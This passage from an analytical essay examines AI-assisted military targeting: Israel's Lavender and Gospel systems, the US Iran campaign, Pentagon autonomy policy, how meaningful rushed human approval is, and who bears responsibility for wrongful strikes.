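The best-documented use of such a threshold on people is Israel's Lavender system. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI-generated targets in the Gaza war that began in October 2023. They said that Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software learned the characteristics of known members, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones, and looked for other people who shared them. At its peak, it marked 37,000 people as potential targets.

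The people who chose the training data had already decided part of the outcome. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training examples of "Hamas operatives" included civil defense workers and employees of the Internal Security Ministry. A model trained this way will flag people whose calls and messages resemble those of civil defense workers. If the staff who test it use the same loose definition of an operative, they will count those matches as correct.

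About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found that 90 percent had the link to Hamas that the software had inferred. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind them. A sample of 400 would normally put that figure within about three percentage points of the truth, so the size of the check was reasonable, but the check measured the list only as it stood on one date. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold." When officers defined membership more broadly, the software also listed police and civil defense personnel.

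In the invented example, staff who had tested only the strict list would believe 86 percent of the names were right, when only 65 percent were right on the list they were using. No published figures show how Lavender's accuracy changed with its threshold. If the 10 percent error rate did hold for all 37,000 names, 3,700 of them were wrong, though not everyone on the list became the target of a strike.

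B. spent about 20 seconds on each suspected junior member, checking only that the person was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. By the working test, B. exercised judgment only about the target's sex. This check could not catch what B. described as the most common mistake, in which a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. Whoever keeps the record of which phone belongs to whom is therefore also making a decision in advance. The problem extends beyond Gaza. In *Inside Israel's AI targeting system*, Bulos describes how phone data can lead to a deadly strike in Lebanon.

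A second system, the Gospel, proposes buildings, tunnels and other places as targets. In a December 2024 investigation, The Washington Post quotes Aviv Kohavi, a former head of the Israeli military, as saying that analysts had produced 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day. Algorithms search years of satellite images for small changes that might indicate a buried rocket launcher. But people decide which kinds of places count as targets, sometimes for reasons that satellite images can't show. One of Abraham's sources described attacks on evacuated high-rises for "deterrence."

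### What the military denies

The Israeli military rejected much of this account. In a statement The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it called Lavender "simply a database" for comparing intelligence sources. It said it used no AI system to predict whether a person was a terrorist, and that analysts had to verify each target independently.

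The denial about prediction is hard to accept because three people told the Post that Lavender scored how likely someone was to be a member. Abraham also obtained a recording of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI center described a system that ranked people by their resemblance to known militants. The speaker said that humans then set the threshold for an attack.

The denial about verification is easier to reconcile with what the officers said, because the military was describing its rules and the officers were describing their practice. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024) points out that the two accounts partly agree. In both, software gathers the data first, but they differ on how much analysis a person does afterward.

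According to the Post, vetting a recommendation from Lavender or the Gospel took from three minutes to five hours. Before the war, two pieces of intelligence from human analysis or sources had to support a Lavender match. The military reduced this to one when the war began, and some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without any. Citing the Post's investigation, Kahn and colleagues write that early reports of reviews lasting seconds were "likely incorrect," and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. The investigation supports the second point better than the first, because one of its sources said that at certain times the only check was whether the target was male. Review probably varied with the target's rank, the unit and the week.

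The Post also found that reports to senior commanders did not state whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human analyst. A commander who wanted stronger evidence before acting on an algorithm's findings could not have known when to ask for it.

More testimony appeared in September 2026 with *NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor named after the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage. In it, 24 Israeli intelligence officers describe how the military approved civilian deaths before each strike, according to the film's website, NAZA Documentary. *‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) calls the killing of civilians calculated and intentional. Zlochin (2026) replies in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* that the film misrepresents a system meant to minimize casualties, and doubts that the film's witnesses had firsthand knowledge of the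 decisions they describe. Israel condemned the film when almost nobody had seen it, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage*.

The account draws on 24 witnesses, so it depends less on any one officer's memory. But Abraham was responsible for both the film and the 2024 investigation, so the two are not fully independent. Overton (2026), in *What the film NAZA reveals about Israel's bombing of Gaza*, separates the film's new material from what was already known. The strongest support for the account of the limits on civilian deaths comes from a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who had helped choose or vet targets.

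### What the software produced and what commanders allowed

The published accounts make it possible to separate Lavender's output from the decisions people made about using it:

| Question | Who or what settled it | Reported answer |
|---|---|---|
| How closely does this person resemble known members? | Lavender | A rating from 1 to 100 |
| Who counts as a member in the training data? | The people who prepared the data | Some civil defense workers and ministry employees, as well as militants |
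| What rating is high enough? | Officers | It varied, and fell when targets ran short |
| May the air force bomb a junior member at home? | The army's leaders | Yes, after October 7 |
| How much human intelligence must support a match? | The military, though some soldiers skipped the check | Two pieces before the war, then one |
| How many civilians may die with a junior member? | The military | Up to 15 or 20 early in the war |

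Lavender supplied only the rating. A more accurate system would have produced fewer wrong names, but would not have changed how many relatives and neighbors the military was prepared to kill along with a correctly identified junior member.

The Israeli military's limit on civilian deaths rose sharply. A former legal adviser to the military told the Post that in 2014 it accepted one civilian death for a high-level militant. According to Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*, which summarizes the New York Times investigation, the military let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians per strike immediately after October 7. From November 2023 it halved that limit for low-level targets. The military acknowledged changing its rules of engagement but said that its methods had consistently followed the law. With the same software and target list, lowering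 the limit from 20 to 10 reduces the maximum number of civilian deaths allowed across 100 strikes from 2,000 to 1,000.

People also made choices in advance about how to estimate the number of civilians present. A soldier told the Post about a formula used for a campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts estimated how many people were in a district by counting the phones connected to a nearby cell tower, then divided that estimate by the number thought to live there. If the result was 25 percent or less, the software showed green and the case could go to a commander.

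Suppose 10,000 people normally live in the district and the tower detects 2,000 phones. The result is 20 percent, so the software shows green. But if two in five of the people still there are children without phones or adults with dead batteries, about 3,300 people, or 33 percent, remain. Even a correct figure would describe the whole district and would not show whether a particular building was empty or full. Human Rights Watch (2024) also asked whether cell-tower data was accurate enough for military decisions.

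OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports the military's claim that the Gospel helped it find enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties. The software could have reduced casualties in an individual strike if it located the target more precisely. But *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, concludes that the military used AI more for speed than for accuracy. The looser limits on civilian deaths could also have outweighed any gain in precision.

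### Are rules made in advance better?

B. gave Abraham a defense of Lavender worth taking seriously. Everyone there had lost people on October 7, B. said, but "the machine did it coldly," and B. trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

The broader case for making rules in advance is that a force can write them before a crisis, have lawyers examine them, test them on old cases and apply them to every file in the same way. Officers who judge each case separately will disagree with one another, and the same officer may decide differently at the end of a night shift. Rules can also restrain officers. When the limit on civilian deaths dropped to five for a time, B. said, attacking became very difficult because officers could not bomb a house if the whole family was home.

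In Gaza, however, the people who set the rules were not calm either. The military raised the limits right after the attack, and B. described superiors shouting for more targets. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war, where the head of the military reported 1,500 strikes and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why there had not been 5,000. A machine can't correct for a threshold that people lowered under that kind of pressure, and it applies that threshold to everyone on the list.

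Another officer argued that there was no time in war to check every junior target. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers worked at the target center around the clock. If all of them had been free to check names, spending 20 minutes on each of the 37,000 would have taken each soldier about 41 hours. They had other work and the list kept changing, so it would have taken longer. Still, the delay would probably have been days or weeks, which commanders could have chosen to accept for people whom B.'s colleagues considered unimportant.

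Even a rule written calmly can't anticipate every case. The people who wrote it may know that people lend each other phones, but someone has to look at the case to find out that this man lent his to his brother on Tuesday.

A fixed limit on civilian deaths also causes a problem because proportionality depends on what a particular attack would achieve. Suppose the limit is 20 and an officer expects 12 civilians to die. If the limit is a ceiling, the officer must still ask whether this target could justify 12 deaths. If it is a permission, the officer can approve the attack without asking. American doctrine treats its regional criteria as a ceiling and requires commanders to judge proportionality even when the expected harm falls below them. Abraham's sources described a permission that covered all suspected junior members, whatever their importance. The Israeli military says its procedures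 require an individual assessment for every target.

Grobman (2026), in *NAZA’s allegation of a system*, objects that the film mistakes inputs for decisions, because intelligence and damage estimates only informed the people who decided. This is a good objection if the limit on civilian deaths was a ceiling, but if it was a permission, an estimate below 20 left the commander little to decide. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, has a title that, read literally, overstates the system's role, because people set the limits and changed them several times within weeks.

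Advance rules work better for some categories than for others. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes weapons that choose their final target within limits people set beforehand, such as missiles that home in on radars. A sensor can detect whether a radar is transmitting, but membership of an organization is much vaguer. One of Abraham's sources asked whether someone who helps without drawing a salary, or who left years ago, counts as a Hamas operative. Software can only apply the answer implied by its training data and threshold.

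Some judgments belong in an advance rule because nobody can make them one strike at a time. Ben Daniel, who calls the campaign in Gaza a genocide, argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions, so that people could approve each strike while nobody examined the total. The Israeli military rejects any suggestion that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. Ben Daniel's point about totals holds whatever the intent was, because an approver who considers one strike with 12 expected deaths cannot judge whether a hundred such strikes that day would be too many. According to the New York Times investigation, the Israeli military had a daily limit on the total number of civilians its strikes could put at risk, and removed it after October 7.

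Advance rules therefore seem best used mainly to forbid strikes, cap harm or send cases back for checking, while someone who has seen the evidence decides whether a particular strike goes ahead. A rule that wrongly permits strikes may repeat the mistake across a whole list before anyone notices. Someone can usually appeal when a rule wrongly blocks a strike, although the block can still do harm, especially to a force under attack.

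Thresholds also need more supervision than they seem to have had in Gaza. A force could treat each change as a formal order, signed by a named officer and announced to every reviewer. Before anyone acts on the names a change adds, staff could check a sample drawn only from them. In the invented example, staff would find that 43 percent of the added names were right, which they could not tell from the 65 percent figure for the whole list.

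### Limits set by a supplier

A company that supplies AI can restrict its use even earlier, before it knows which war the software will be used in. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic wanted to rule out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the company's designation as a supply-chain risk. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

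The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

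The general arguments about advance rules also apply to limits set by a developer. A developer may know better than its customers how a model fails, and it can set limits before a war puts pressure on anyone. But it can't foresee every situation in which a commander might need the model, and voters can't remove its executives. A government also has good reason to worry that a supplier could change or withdraw a tool during an operation. That worry supports settling the terms before a force depends on the software, and choosing another supplier if the two sides can't agree. It is a weaker reason to penalize a company for proposing terms.

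A ban on autonomous weapons would also not cover most of the choices in this section. It would not have prohibited Lavender as Abraham's sources described it, because a person approved each strike, even if only after 20 seconds. To affect a system like that, a supplier would have to restrict earlier steps, for example by forbidding customers to rate individuals as likely militants or by requiring a new accuracy test whenever they lower a threshold. The supplier would then need a way to learn what its customers were doing, which would be difficult on classified networks.

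## What final approval amounts to under high volume

Every targeting system described so far leaves a person at the end who approves the strike. "Approving" can mean at least four different acts. In the warehouse example, they would look like this:

| Act | What the approver asks | What the approver needs | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding afresh | Should we strike this building at all? | Images, intercepts, the agencies' disagreements, facts about the neighbors, other ways to get the same result | An hour, or days if it takes a new image |
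| Reviewing the file | Does the evidence in the folder support its conclusion? | The full folder, with dates and sources | 10 to 30 minutes |
| Checking procedure | Did the agencies vote, did a lawyer advise, did someone estimate civilian harm? | A record of each step | One or two minutes |
| Signing | Is this the item I am supposed to authorize? | A name or number on a list | Seconds |

The times are guesses for a simple building. An approver who decides afresh might learn about the grain merchant, or suggest hitting the trucks on an empty road instead. One who reviews the file will find the merchant only if the file mentions the lease. A procedure check can reveal a missing vote, but it will pass a file even if people did every step badly. Requiring a signature still stops anyone without authority from ordering a strike.

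An approver can judge some questions afresh and take the answers to others on trust. A commander may decide for himself or herself whether the campaign needs the warehouse destroyed this week, but trust that the building holds ammunition. That is sensible if someone earlier in the chain checked the ammunition claim carefully. Under American doctrine, commanders are expected to rely on such checks, since the list they approve only summarizes each target. Final approval therefore seldom meant a full review even before AI, and high volume is dangerous mainly because it also puts pressure on the people whose work the commander relies on.

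### The official argument

American officials say that AI has not displaced human judgment. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Policy requires human judgment over the use of force.
2. A person approves every strike.
3. Approving a strike means exercising judgment about it.
4. So human judgment is preserved.

Admiral Cooper gave the best-known version of the second premise in a video on March 11, 2026, during the war with Iran. Cooper said humans would always decide "what to shoot and what not to shoot and when to shoot," while AI could reduce work that took hours or days to seconds. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) adds that Cooper did not name a specific AI system. At a Pentagon briefing on April 16, Cooper said "humans are always in the loop in this process," according to IANS's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*.

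US Army Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau, who works with AI, argues in *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (Global Security Review, 2026) that analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review it, and commanders decide and set the acceptable risk. His argument is stronger than Cooper's because it doesn't need the approver to do everything. If an analyst and a lawyer have each studied the warehouse, a commander's quick signature may be all that is still needed.

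Supporters of automation often say that it frees people for harder cases. Cooper said the tools help leaders "cut through the noise." Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that software could shorten the 72-hour cycle for planning air sorties and require fewer people, while maintaining quality and human judgment. This is a forecast, since nobody has yet built software for that purpose.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

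The first premise rests largely on Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012 and most recently updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress. The Pentagon's summary of the 2023 version gives four main requirements:

- Designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."
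- People who authorize or operate the weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement.
- A weapon must have performed well under realistic conditions.
- Any AI in it must be consistent with the department's ethical principles.

The first requirement concerns design, so a screen with a button that opens the full folder counts as allowing judgment, even if nobody has time to press it. The directive sets no minimum time for a decision or minimum amount of evidence that an approver must see.

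The directive also fits decision-support systems poorly. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon mentions finding potential targets and pointing them out to an operator, but only as functions of a weapon. Maven doesn't fire anything, so on the most natural reading it falls outside the directive, even though it can influence thousands of strikes. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, compared the two kinds of system and found that both affect the human role in targeting decisions.

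CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing this gap by treating the software that merges sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. The main benefit is that Maven would then have to pass tests under realistic conditions. The difficulty is deciding which parts to test and how often, because the platform has many uses and staff sometimes retrain its models overnight.

Even without that change, commanders who use Maven have legal duties, including doing everything feasible to verify a target. But Directive 3000.09 was not written for decision support, so it does not prove that policy protects judgment there.

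Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a January 2026 Pentagon memo on AI "apparently removed" the human-judgment requirement. The directive seems to have kept it, since the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* still described the requirement as established policy in June. On June 5, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year after that.

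A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth about the risks of a hurried revision and asked how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if the new text shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argued for updating the definitions without replacing them. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline.

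The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put a stronger version into law. Its draft of the annual defense bill would make the Pentagon "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment," not just design systems that allow it. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the bill would also bar the military from using AI to plan attacks unless the planning incorporates such judgment. That wording would cover decision-support systems. But the bill doesn't describe what that judgment involves, so a command might argue that a click meets the requirement.

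### How fast the Iran campaign moved

Critics of the campaign mostly accept that a person approved each strike. Feldstein (2026) writes in *The Unintended Consequences of Iran's Asymmetric Strategy and America's AI War* that finished target packages went to commanding officers for final approval. The dispute is over the third premise, and it depends on how many targets people had to review and how much time they had.

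The United States hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 by March 5, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The article quotes Cooper describing the effort as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. In the March 11 video, Cooper put the total at more than 5,500. Feldstein puts it at more than 13,000 by the ceasefire.

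The first day was exceptional, and subtracting it from Cooper's total leaves about 4,500 targets over the next ten days or so, or roughly 450 a day. These figures count targets hit and exclude any that reviewers refused. A military base may contribute dozens of targets, which staff could review together because much of the evidence is the same. This saves time, but it can also lead reviewers to mistake a school beside a naval compound for part of the base.

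Much less is known about the number of reviewers. Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* reports that AI "apparently" reduced the work in Iran to about 20 people. That number matches the XVIII Airborne Corps's exercises, where 20 people did the work of a 2,000-person cell from 2003. It is not a count of Central Command's own staff, which the command does not appear to have published. Central Command's campaign was far larger than the corps's exercises, so it may well have used many more people.

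### Fourteen minutes per target

Twenty people are still a useful starting point for a calculation. Suppose each works one 12-hour shift a day and does nothing but review targets:

20 people × 12 hours × 60 minutes = 14,400 person-minutes a day

With 1,000 targets, that is 14.4 minutes per target. If the intelligence, the law and the expected civilian harm each need a separate check, each check gets 4.8 minutes. Meals, briefings and handovers would reduce this. A reviewer could check procedure in 4.8 minutes but would struggle to review a file, going by the rough times in the table of approvals. At 450 targets a day, the time rises to 32 minutes per target, or almost 11 minutes per check.

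The last person in the chain may have much less time for each target. If every target passes through a single approver's post that is staffed around the clock, 1,000 targets a day leave 86 seconds for each. A commander can delegate approval to several officers, and probably would, but then nobody sees the whole list.

The average matters less than how the staff divide the time. If they spend one minute on each of 900 routine targets, they have 135 minutes for each of the other 100, enough to review those files thoroughly and decide some of them from scratch. This is the best form of the claim that automation frees people for harder cases, but it depends on knowing which cases are hard. The Minab record described a fixed building at a known naval facility, so a staff that sorted by apparent difficulty could easily have put it among the 900. Reviewing a random sample of the routine targets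 as thoroughly as the hard ones would help, because it would show how often targets were wrongly classed as routine.

Automation also frees people only if they stay. If staff once spent only 3 percent of their time on analysis, as Drew Cukor estimated, then with 1,000 targets a day and 12-hour shifts, different staffs would have the following time for it:

| People | Share of time spent on analysis | Analysis per target |
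|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3% | 43 minutes |
| 2,000 | 50% | 12 hours |
| 20 | 3% | 26 seconds |
| 20 | 100% | 14 minutes |
| 84 | 100% | 1 hour |

Cukor's figure is a recollection, and the 2003 cell may not have handled 1,000 targets a day. Still, the comparison shows that a force can automate every clerical task and end up with a third as much human analysis per target if it also cuts the staff from 2,000 to 20. More encouragingly, the last row shows that 84 people could give each of 1,000 targets an hour of attention. That is a small number compared with the 50,000 Americans who Cooper said were deployed in and around the Middle East. Trained reviewers are scarce, but a military can fix that shortage before a war.

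### Targets reviewed before the war

The calculation assumes that all review happens on the day of the strike, which is probably wrong for the first day of a planned war. Staff can build and check folders on fixed sites for months or years, so the approver may be confirming a decision that others made carefully.

Suppose 800 of the first 1,000 targets came from existing plans. If 20 reviewers spent five minutes refreshing each one, they would have 52 minutes for each of the 200 new targets. If the same team had worked full time on the 800 during the month before the war, it could have spent nine hours on each. On these numbers, the first day, which critics cite most often, would be weak evidence of careless approval. The slower days afterward could be more worrying if staff were developing new targets as they went.

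No public breakdown separates new targets from those reviewed earlier. Feldstein writes that Maven identified and ranked targets "in real time" during the war, but does not say what share of them were new. An earlier review helps only if the facts have stayed the same, so the reviewer would have to spend the five minutes on the day checking what has changed since the last image. A reviewer who merely confirms that the earlier review took place is again checking only procedure.

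A quick signature can be appropriate for a well-prepared target. But it shows that someone in the chain exercised judgment only if the record also shows who examined the evidence, when they examined it, and how old it was.

### What Congress heard in September

On September 16, 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses:

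- Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA
- Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance
- Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace
- Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch
- Joe Chapa of the Applied Ethics Center at the University of Massachusetts Boston

That evening, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that witnesses had told Congress human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI helps to make. This directly challenges the third premise. But none of the five witnesses represented the Pentagon or a company that builds targeting software, the organizations that hold the logs. Their testimony was expert opinion rather than evidence of how long anyone at Central Command looked at a file.

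In his May article, Feldstein explained that some of the friction Maven removed was waste, such as copying data between spreadsheets, but some was deliberate checkpoints where someone had to sign before a target could move on. He reports that the software drafted "automated legal justifications" and that the whole process took "four clicks." A lawyer who starts from a finished justification can accept it without the effort of reviewing it, so legal review could gradually become just signing, without any change in the rules.

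Feldstein also argues that when officers have about 70 seconds to decide, the design pushes them toward approval even when confidence is low. That figure comes from the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, not the measured pace in Iran, where 1,000 targets took a day. The argument about bias is also incomplete, because the effect of haste depends on what happens when time runs out. Haste produces approvals if unfinished files go forward, but delays if they drop off the list. A force could drop unfinished files on fixed targets and lose little, since a building will still be there the next day.

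The damage in Iran isn't enough to determine how good the reviews were. Feldstein cites a New York Times count of at least 22 damaged schools and 17 damaged health facilities, and an Iranian Red Crescent count of 763 schools and 316 health facilities. Some of these may have been struck by mistake. Others may have stood next to a target that people had reviewed carefully, and a commander had accepted the risk to nearby buildings.

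Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for United Nations talks in June, extends the concern beyond identification. Its list of decisions into which militaries are bringing AI includes how to weigh expected harm to civilians. If an approver receives the result of that weighing as a number or a green light, they have little left to decide.

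Fecteau, who defends the official position, shares some of this worry, writing that people may make the final call and still "increasingly validate model logic rather than independently challenge it." Fecteau thinks bad intelligence, not AI, probably caused the Minab strike, and notes that people had validated the target with satellite imagery and intelligence reviews. If so, the case supports the second premise and counts against the third, because people approved the strike at several points and none of them caught the error.

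### Measuring whether review is real

A military could replace much of this argument with data. The easiest figure to collect is the refusal rate, the share of nominations that reviewers reject. It is also easy to misread. Let e be the share of nominations that are wrong, d the share of wrong ones that reviewers refuse, and f the share of sound ones they refuse:

refusal rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

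Suppose 4 percent of nominations are wrong. A careful staff that refuses 70 percent of the wrong ones and 5 percent of the sound ones refuses 7.6 percent overall. A staff that refuses files at random could have the same refusal rate but would catch only 7.6 percent of the wrong ones. A very low rate is more informative. If reviewers refuse only 1 percent of files when 4 percent are wrong, they catch at most a quarter of the errors. Each step also needs its own refusal rate, because an approver may have little to refuse if the analysts have already removed the bad cases.

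Software can record how long a reviewer had each file open and which images they looked at. A minimum review time is a useful check, since nobody can study a target folder in 20 seconds. Above that minimum, time is poor evidence of careful review, because a file can stay open while the reviewer is on the telephone. Average review time also can't show whether staff spread their time evenly or saved most of it for the hard cases.

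Planting errors comes closest to measuring whether reviewers catch real ones. Airports already test their screeners this way, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. A targeting staff could add files with known faults, such as one that lists a building as a barracks when it became a clinic two years ago, and count how many the reviewers stop. If they stop 35 out of 50, the true rate is probably between 56 and 81 percent, so even a modest test could distinguish real review from mere signing. The planted faults have to resemble those that occur in practice, and the files must never reach a unit that could fire on them. Running the test on copies outside the live system would be safer, but reviewers might then guess they were being tested and take more care than usual.

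A variation would test approvers directly by giving two groups the same file, except that one version mentions a school next door. If both groups approve it equally often, either they didn't read the file or the school made no difference to them, and a commander would want to know about either problem.

Some of this could start below the level of national policy. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the standards for human judgment among Australia's allies and offers five draft procedures that individual units could develop before formal doctrine appears.

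No military appears to publish refusal rates, review times or results of tests with planted errors for AI-assisted targeting. The known review times for Lavender came from soldiers who talked to journalists. The United States may be unable to produce some of these figures. Central Command could not tell Airwars whether a particular strike had used AI, and a military needs to know which strikes used AI to work out how often people refused the software's nominations.

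Militaries have a reason for some secrecy, since an enemy who knew which faults reviewers miss could build better decoys. A yearly refusal rate would reveal much less, and Congress could receive the detailed results in classified form. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposed questions for lawmakers to ask defense officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians. A good question would be how many of the targets nominated in the first week of the Iran war were rejected by a person, and at which step.

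## Who answers for the result

When a strike kills the wrong people, "Who is responsible?" can mean any of four questions:

- Who caused the deaths? A person did if the deaths would not have happened without something they did or failed to do.
- Who is to blame? A person is if they acted wrongly, knew or should have known better, and could have done otherwise.
- Who is liable? A person, company or state is if the law allows someone to punish them or make them pay.
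- Who is accountable? A person is if they must explain the decision and bear the consequences if it was wrong.

A drunk driver who kills someone has caused the death, is to blame for it, is liable for it and has to explain it. These don't always go together. A careful driver can cause the death of a child who runs into the road and not be to blame. A delivery company can be liable for a crash its driver caused, and a minister may have to explain a mistake nobody had told them about. AI in the middle of a targeting chain separates them further, because software can help cause deaths, but it makes no sense to blame or fine it, and only people can explain why they relied on it.

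### Five people and one system

In the invented warehouse case, suppose the building really is a grain store. The software has filed the report of the grain merchant's phone calls under another building two streets away, and it labels the warehouse an ammunition store. The strike kills four workers who are loading grain. Five people played a part:

| Person | What they did | Did it help cause the deaths? | How much are they to blame? |
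|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer at the supplier | Built the function that matches reports to buildings, found that it misplaces 2 percent of them, and said so in the manual | Yes | Little, if the warning was clear |
| Analyst | Confirmed the army trucks and accepted the label, with five minutes for the file | Yes | Some, because a wider search would have found the report |
| Estimator of civilian harm | Assumed that nobody works in an ammunition store at night, and entered zero expected deaths | Perhaps, though the commander might have accepted four deaths | Some |
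| Lawyer | Read the folder and advised that the strike would be lawful | Yes | Little, unless something in the folder looked odd |
| Commander | Approved a one-line summary | Yes | It depends on whether the commander knew how little time the staff had |

People will disagree about the last column, but none of these faults seems to match four deaths.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn can do harm for which nobody is rightly responsible. The argument has four steps:

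1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and having alternatives.
2. The manual of an ordinary machine describes what it will do. An operator who uses the machine as described takes over control and responsibility. If the machine behaves differently, the manufacturer is responsible.
3. A machine that goes on learning while in use changes its own behavior, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict it.
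4. For some of what such a machine does, then, nobody has enough control to be responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is an elevator that learns a building's traffic patterns and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour.

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies the idea to war by imagining an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers could not have predicted this, and the officer who sent it did not control its choice. Nobody can punish the machine, because it can't suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are too young to answer for what they do. In Sparrow's view, a just war requires that someone can answer for each death, so it would be wrong to use these weapons. A version of the problem arises when a person makes the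 final decision but depends on AI, as when a pilot fires at an icon that software has marked as hostile.

The grain store leaves a smaller responsibility gap than Sparrow's aircraft, because the software made an ordinary filing error and the engineer had published its error rate. Matthias dismisses such rates too quickly when he argues that knowing 97 percent of elevators run close to their best is no guarantee against a mistake. If a force processes 1,000 files with ten reports in each, a 2 percent error rate means about 200 misplaced reports. Nobody could have predicted this particular error, but someone decided to use the software on that scale without a check that would catch such errors, and that decision was under human control.

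If nobody knew the error rate because nobody had tested the latest version, someone is to blame for using it untested. A gap in responsibility remains only for errors that careful testing would have missed. As Matthias notes, societies already treat some losses as accidents and share the cost. A state can compensate the grain workers' families without finding anyone to blame.

### Does the commander close the gap?

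A common military reply is that no gap exists, because the commander answers for everything the force does. Champagne and Tonkens defend a version of this in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, arguing that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for a machine's actions, like someone who signs a blank check.

Having an officer agree in advance to answer for the software's errors works well for accountability. Everyone knows before the strike who will have to explain it, and the officer has a reason to insist on tests. The agreement doesn't settle who is to blame, because an officer can accept blame for an error without having done anything wrong. Sparrow worries that such an arrangement would punish officers for things they could not control. That worry is stronger if headquarters ordered them to use the software than if they were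 free to refuse it.

Command responsibility is narrower as a legal doctrine than as a slogan. It makes commanders criminally liable for crimes by their subordinates that they failed to prevent or punish. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, a military commander can be liable for crimes that the commander should have known about. A civilian superior must have known about the crimes or consciously disregarded clear information about them, a test that Just Security applies to commanders. Both tests require a subordinate to have committed a crime, so the commander is not liable under this doctrine if the analyst made an honest mistake about the grain store.

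### Many hands

When many officials contribute to a decision, it is difficult to hold any one of them responsible. Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands, and rejected the usual solutions of blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the whole organization. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) instead asks whether each person's action or omission helped cause the outcome and, if so, whether they acted out of ignorance or under compulsion.

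Assigning responsibility is largely a matter of sorting good excuses from bad ones. The lawyer in the grain store case might say that any other lawyer would have cleared the same folder. If that excuse works for the lawyer, it also works for every possible replacement, and nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an action as a cause when the result would not have happened without it if nobody else had been ready to do the same.

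Ignorance excuses people only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. The commander could not have foreseen that the software would misplace this report, but Thompson holds superiors responsible for mistakes of a kind they should have expected. A commander who gives analysts five minutes per file should expect them to miss things, so some of the blame moves from the analyst to whoever set the staffing and the pace.

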